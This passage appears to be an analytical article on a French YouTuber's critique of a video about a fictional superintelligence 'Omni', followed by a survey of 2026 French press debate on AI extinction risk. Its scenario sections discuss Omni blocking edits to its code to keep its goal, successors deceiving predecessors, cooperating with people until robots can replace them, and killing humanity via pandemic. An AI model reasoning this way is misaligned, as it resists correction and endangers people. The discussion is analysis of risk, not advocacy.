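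Valia seems to be an ongoing goal, because if Omni wants it to be permanent, Omni has to protect it for as long as it can. With a 0.1 per cent chance of losing Valia each year, Omni would have about a 37 per cent chance of keeping it for a thousand years. Cutting the yearly risk to 0.01 per cent would raise that to about 90 per cent. So even as JulienG describes the plot, Omni has something close to the unbounded goal that he says is missing, though the video may not explain why anyone should expect a real AI to have one.

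### Successors

According to JulienG, Omni blocks every change to its code so that it can keep its goal, yet it also designs its own successors. He considers this a contradiction, because Omni risks changing its goal when it rewrites itself. A new version might also lie to the old one, which might not be able to tell.

Omni would face the same alignment problem as its makers. Bostrom's list includes both improving one's abilities and preserving one's goal, and Omni could do both if it could check that its goal stayed the same. Checking may be very hard in a trained network, where goals and abilities are not in separate parts that an engineer could swap. Small risks would also add up. If each new version had a 99 per cent chance of keeping the goal, the chance that the goal survived fifty versions would be about 61 per cent.

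An AI that understood this might stop improving itself, which would be good for humans if it stopped early enough. But it could safely stop only if it had no serious rivals. JulienG expects there to be many AIs, and one that paused would fall behind the rest, so his first objection weakens this one. AI companies give much the same reason for not slowing down.

### Leaving for space

The video brings in space only at the end. JulienG thinks a superintelligence would want to go there from the start, because energy, cooling and room are limited on Earth. He argues that an AI that cared only about itself would be foolish to wreck the mild environment that suits its computers, and that razing the Earth would be an absurd detour for one that wanted to expand. He imagines it behaving like a teenager who wants a flat of their own and some peace, and leaving humanity in a quiet corner. He says he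 is speculating, and criticizes the video for not admitting that it is too.

The dilemma treats killing people and ruining the planet as the same act. A pandemic could kill people and leave the climate, mines and power stations intact. Computers do not need crops or clean drinking water, so the planet could also become deadly to people long before it became unusable for machines. An AI could not simply leave Earth either, because it would have to build its first rockets and factories from the planet's resources, and the people it left behind could build a competitor.

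JulienG's argument is more convincing as a reason for an AI not to attack early. Until robots can run mines, chip factories and power grids, an AI needs people to do so and has good reason to cooperate. This could delay a catastrophe for many years, but it doesn't rule one out.

JulienG also disputes the video's comparison of Omni to humans, who cut down their own forest before moving on to others. He says burning and farming partly shaped many forests once thought untouched, as the archaeologist Stéphen Rostain has argued about the Amazon. He concludes that intelligent agents transform their surroundings more than they turn them into desert. That may well be true, but transforming a place can still eliminate many of its previous inhabitants, as planting an orchard does, even when no one aims at destruction.

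### The French dispute over extinction stories

JulienG also objects to what the video leaves out. He expects AI to end much outsourced intellectual work, such as software development in India, and fears that the United States and China will learn about projects inside countless organisations through the models people there use every day. Several French journalists made a related complaint a few months later, when extinction was major news. Baba Aissa (2026), in *Ils prédisent l'apocalypse par l'IA, c'est quoi les AI doomers ?*, attributes the return of the word "doomer" mainly to the heavily publicised resignation of Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher.

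Two of the critical pieces concern the genre as a whole, not The Flares in particular. *L'IA va tous nous tuer* (Prévost, 2026), published on the media-criticism site Arrêt sur images, describes a week of "media panic" over hacking machines, a whistleblower's prophecy and probabilities of extinction, and says this greatly pleased the industry. *IA : à qui profite la peur de la fin du monde ?* (Benoit, 2026), published in the independent outlet Blast, argues that existential risk is a deliberately vague idea. Benoit says it attracts investors' money, lets the AI giants write the rules, and distracts the public from real damage such as energy use and threatened jobs.

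A company can profit from a reputation for building something immensely powerful, but a warning that is useful to the industry can still be true. The charge also fits Selle badly, because he sends worried viewers to Pause IA, and a pause would stop the companies from developing the products their investors are paying for. Benoit's point about distraction applies to him better, if JulienG is right that the Omni video ignores economic and political effects.

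*Pourquoi l'IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026), from NVO, the magazine of the CGT trade union, goes further and calls the extinction theory a belief that research has tirelessly refuted. That overstates the evidence. Researchers have challenged particular scenarios and timetables, but no experiment has shown that people could control a superintelligence, and many specialists take the danger seriously.

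The dispute does not follow the usual political lines. *Fin du monde* (2026), from the radical left-wing site Contre Attaque, treats near-term extinction as a real possibility and blames a handful of tech oligarchs who face neither control nor debate. *Operation IApocalypse* (2026), an opinion piece in the right-wing outlet Atlantico, suggests that someone orchestrated the success of the viral warning. People can therefore distrust the technology companies and hold either view of the risk.

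*L'IA pourrait-elle vraiment provoquer la disparition de l'humanité ?* (2026), a Numerama article from The Conversation, compares five scenarios. One is a very powerful AI that, like Omni, pursues its goals regardless of human survival. Others include biological weapons made with an AI's help and a nuclear war that AI helps to start. The article suggests that the most credible danger may be AI's effect on societies, through unemployment, disinformation and division. JulienG's objections apply almost entirely to scenarios like Omni's. A biological attack would require only a capable model and a person who wants to kill, not a single AI with a permanent goal or a journey into space. This is close to the danger Selle described in his 2022 essay.
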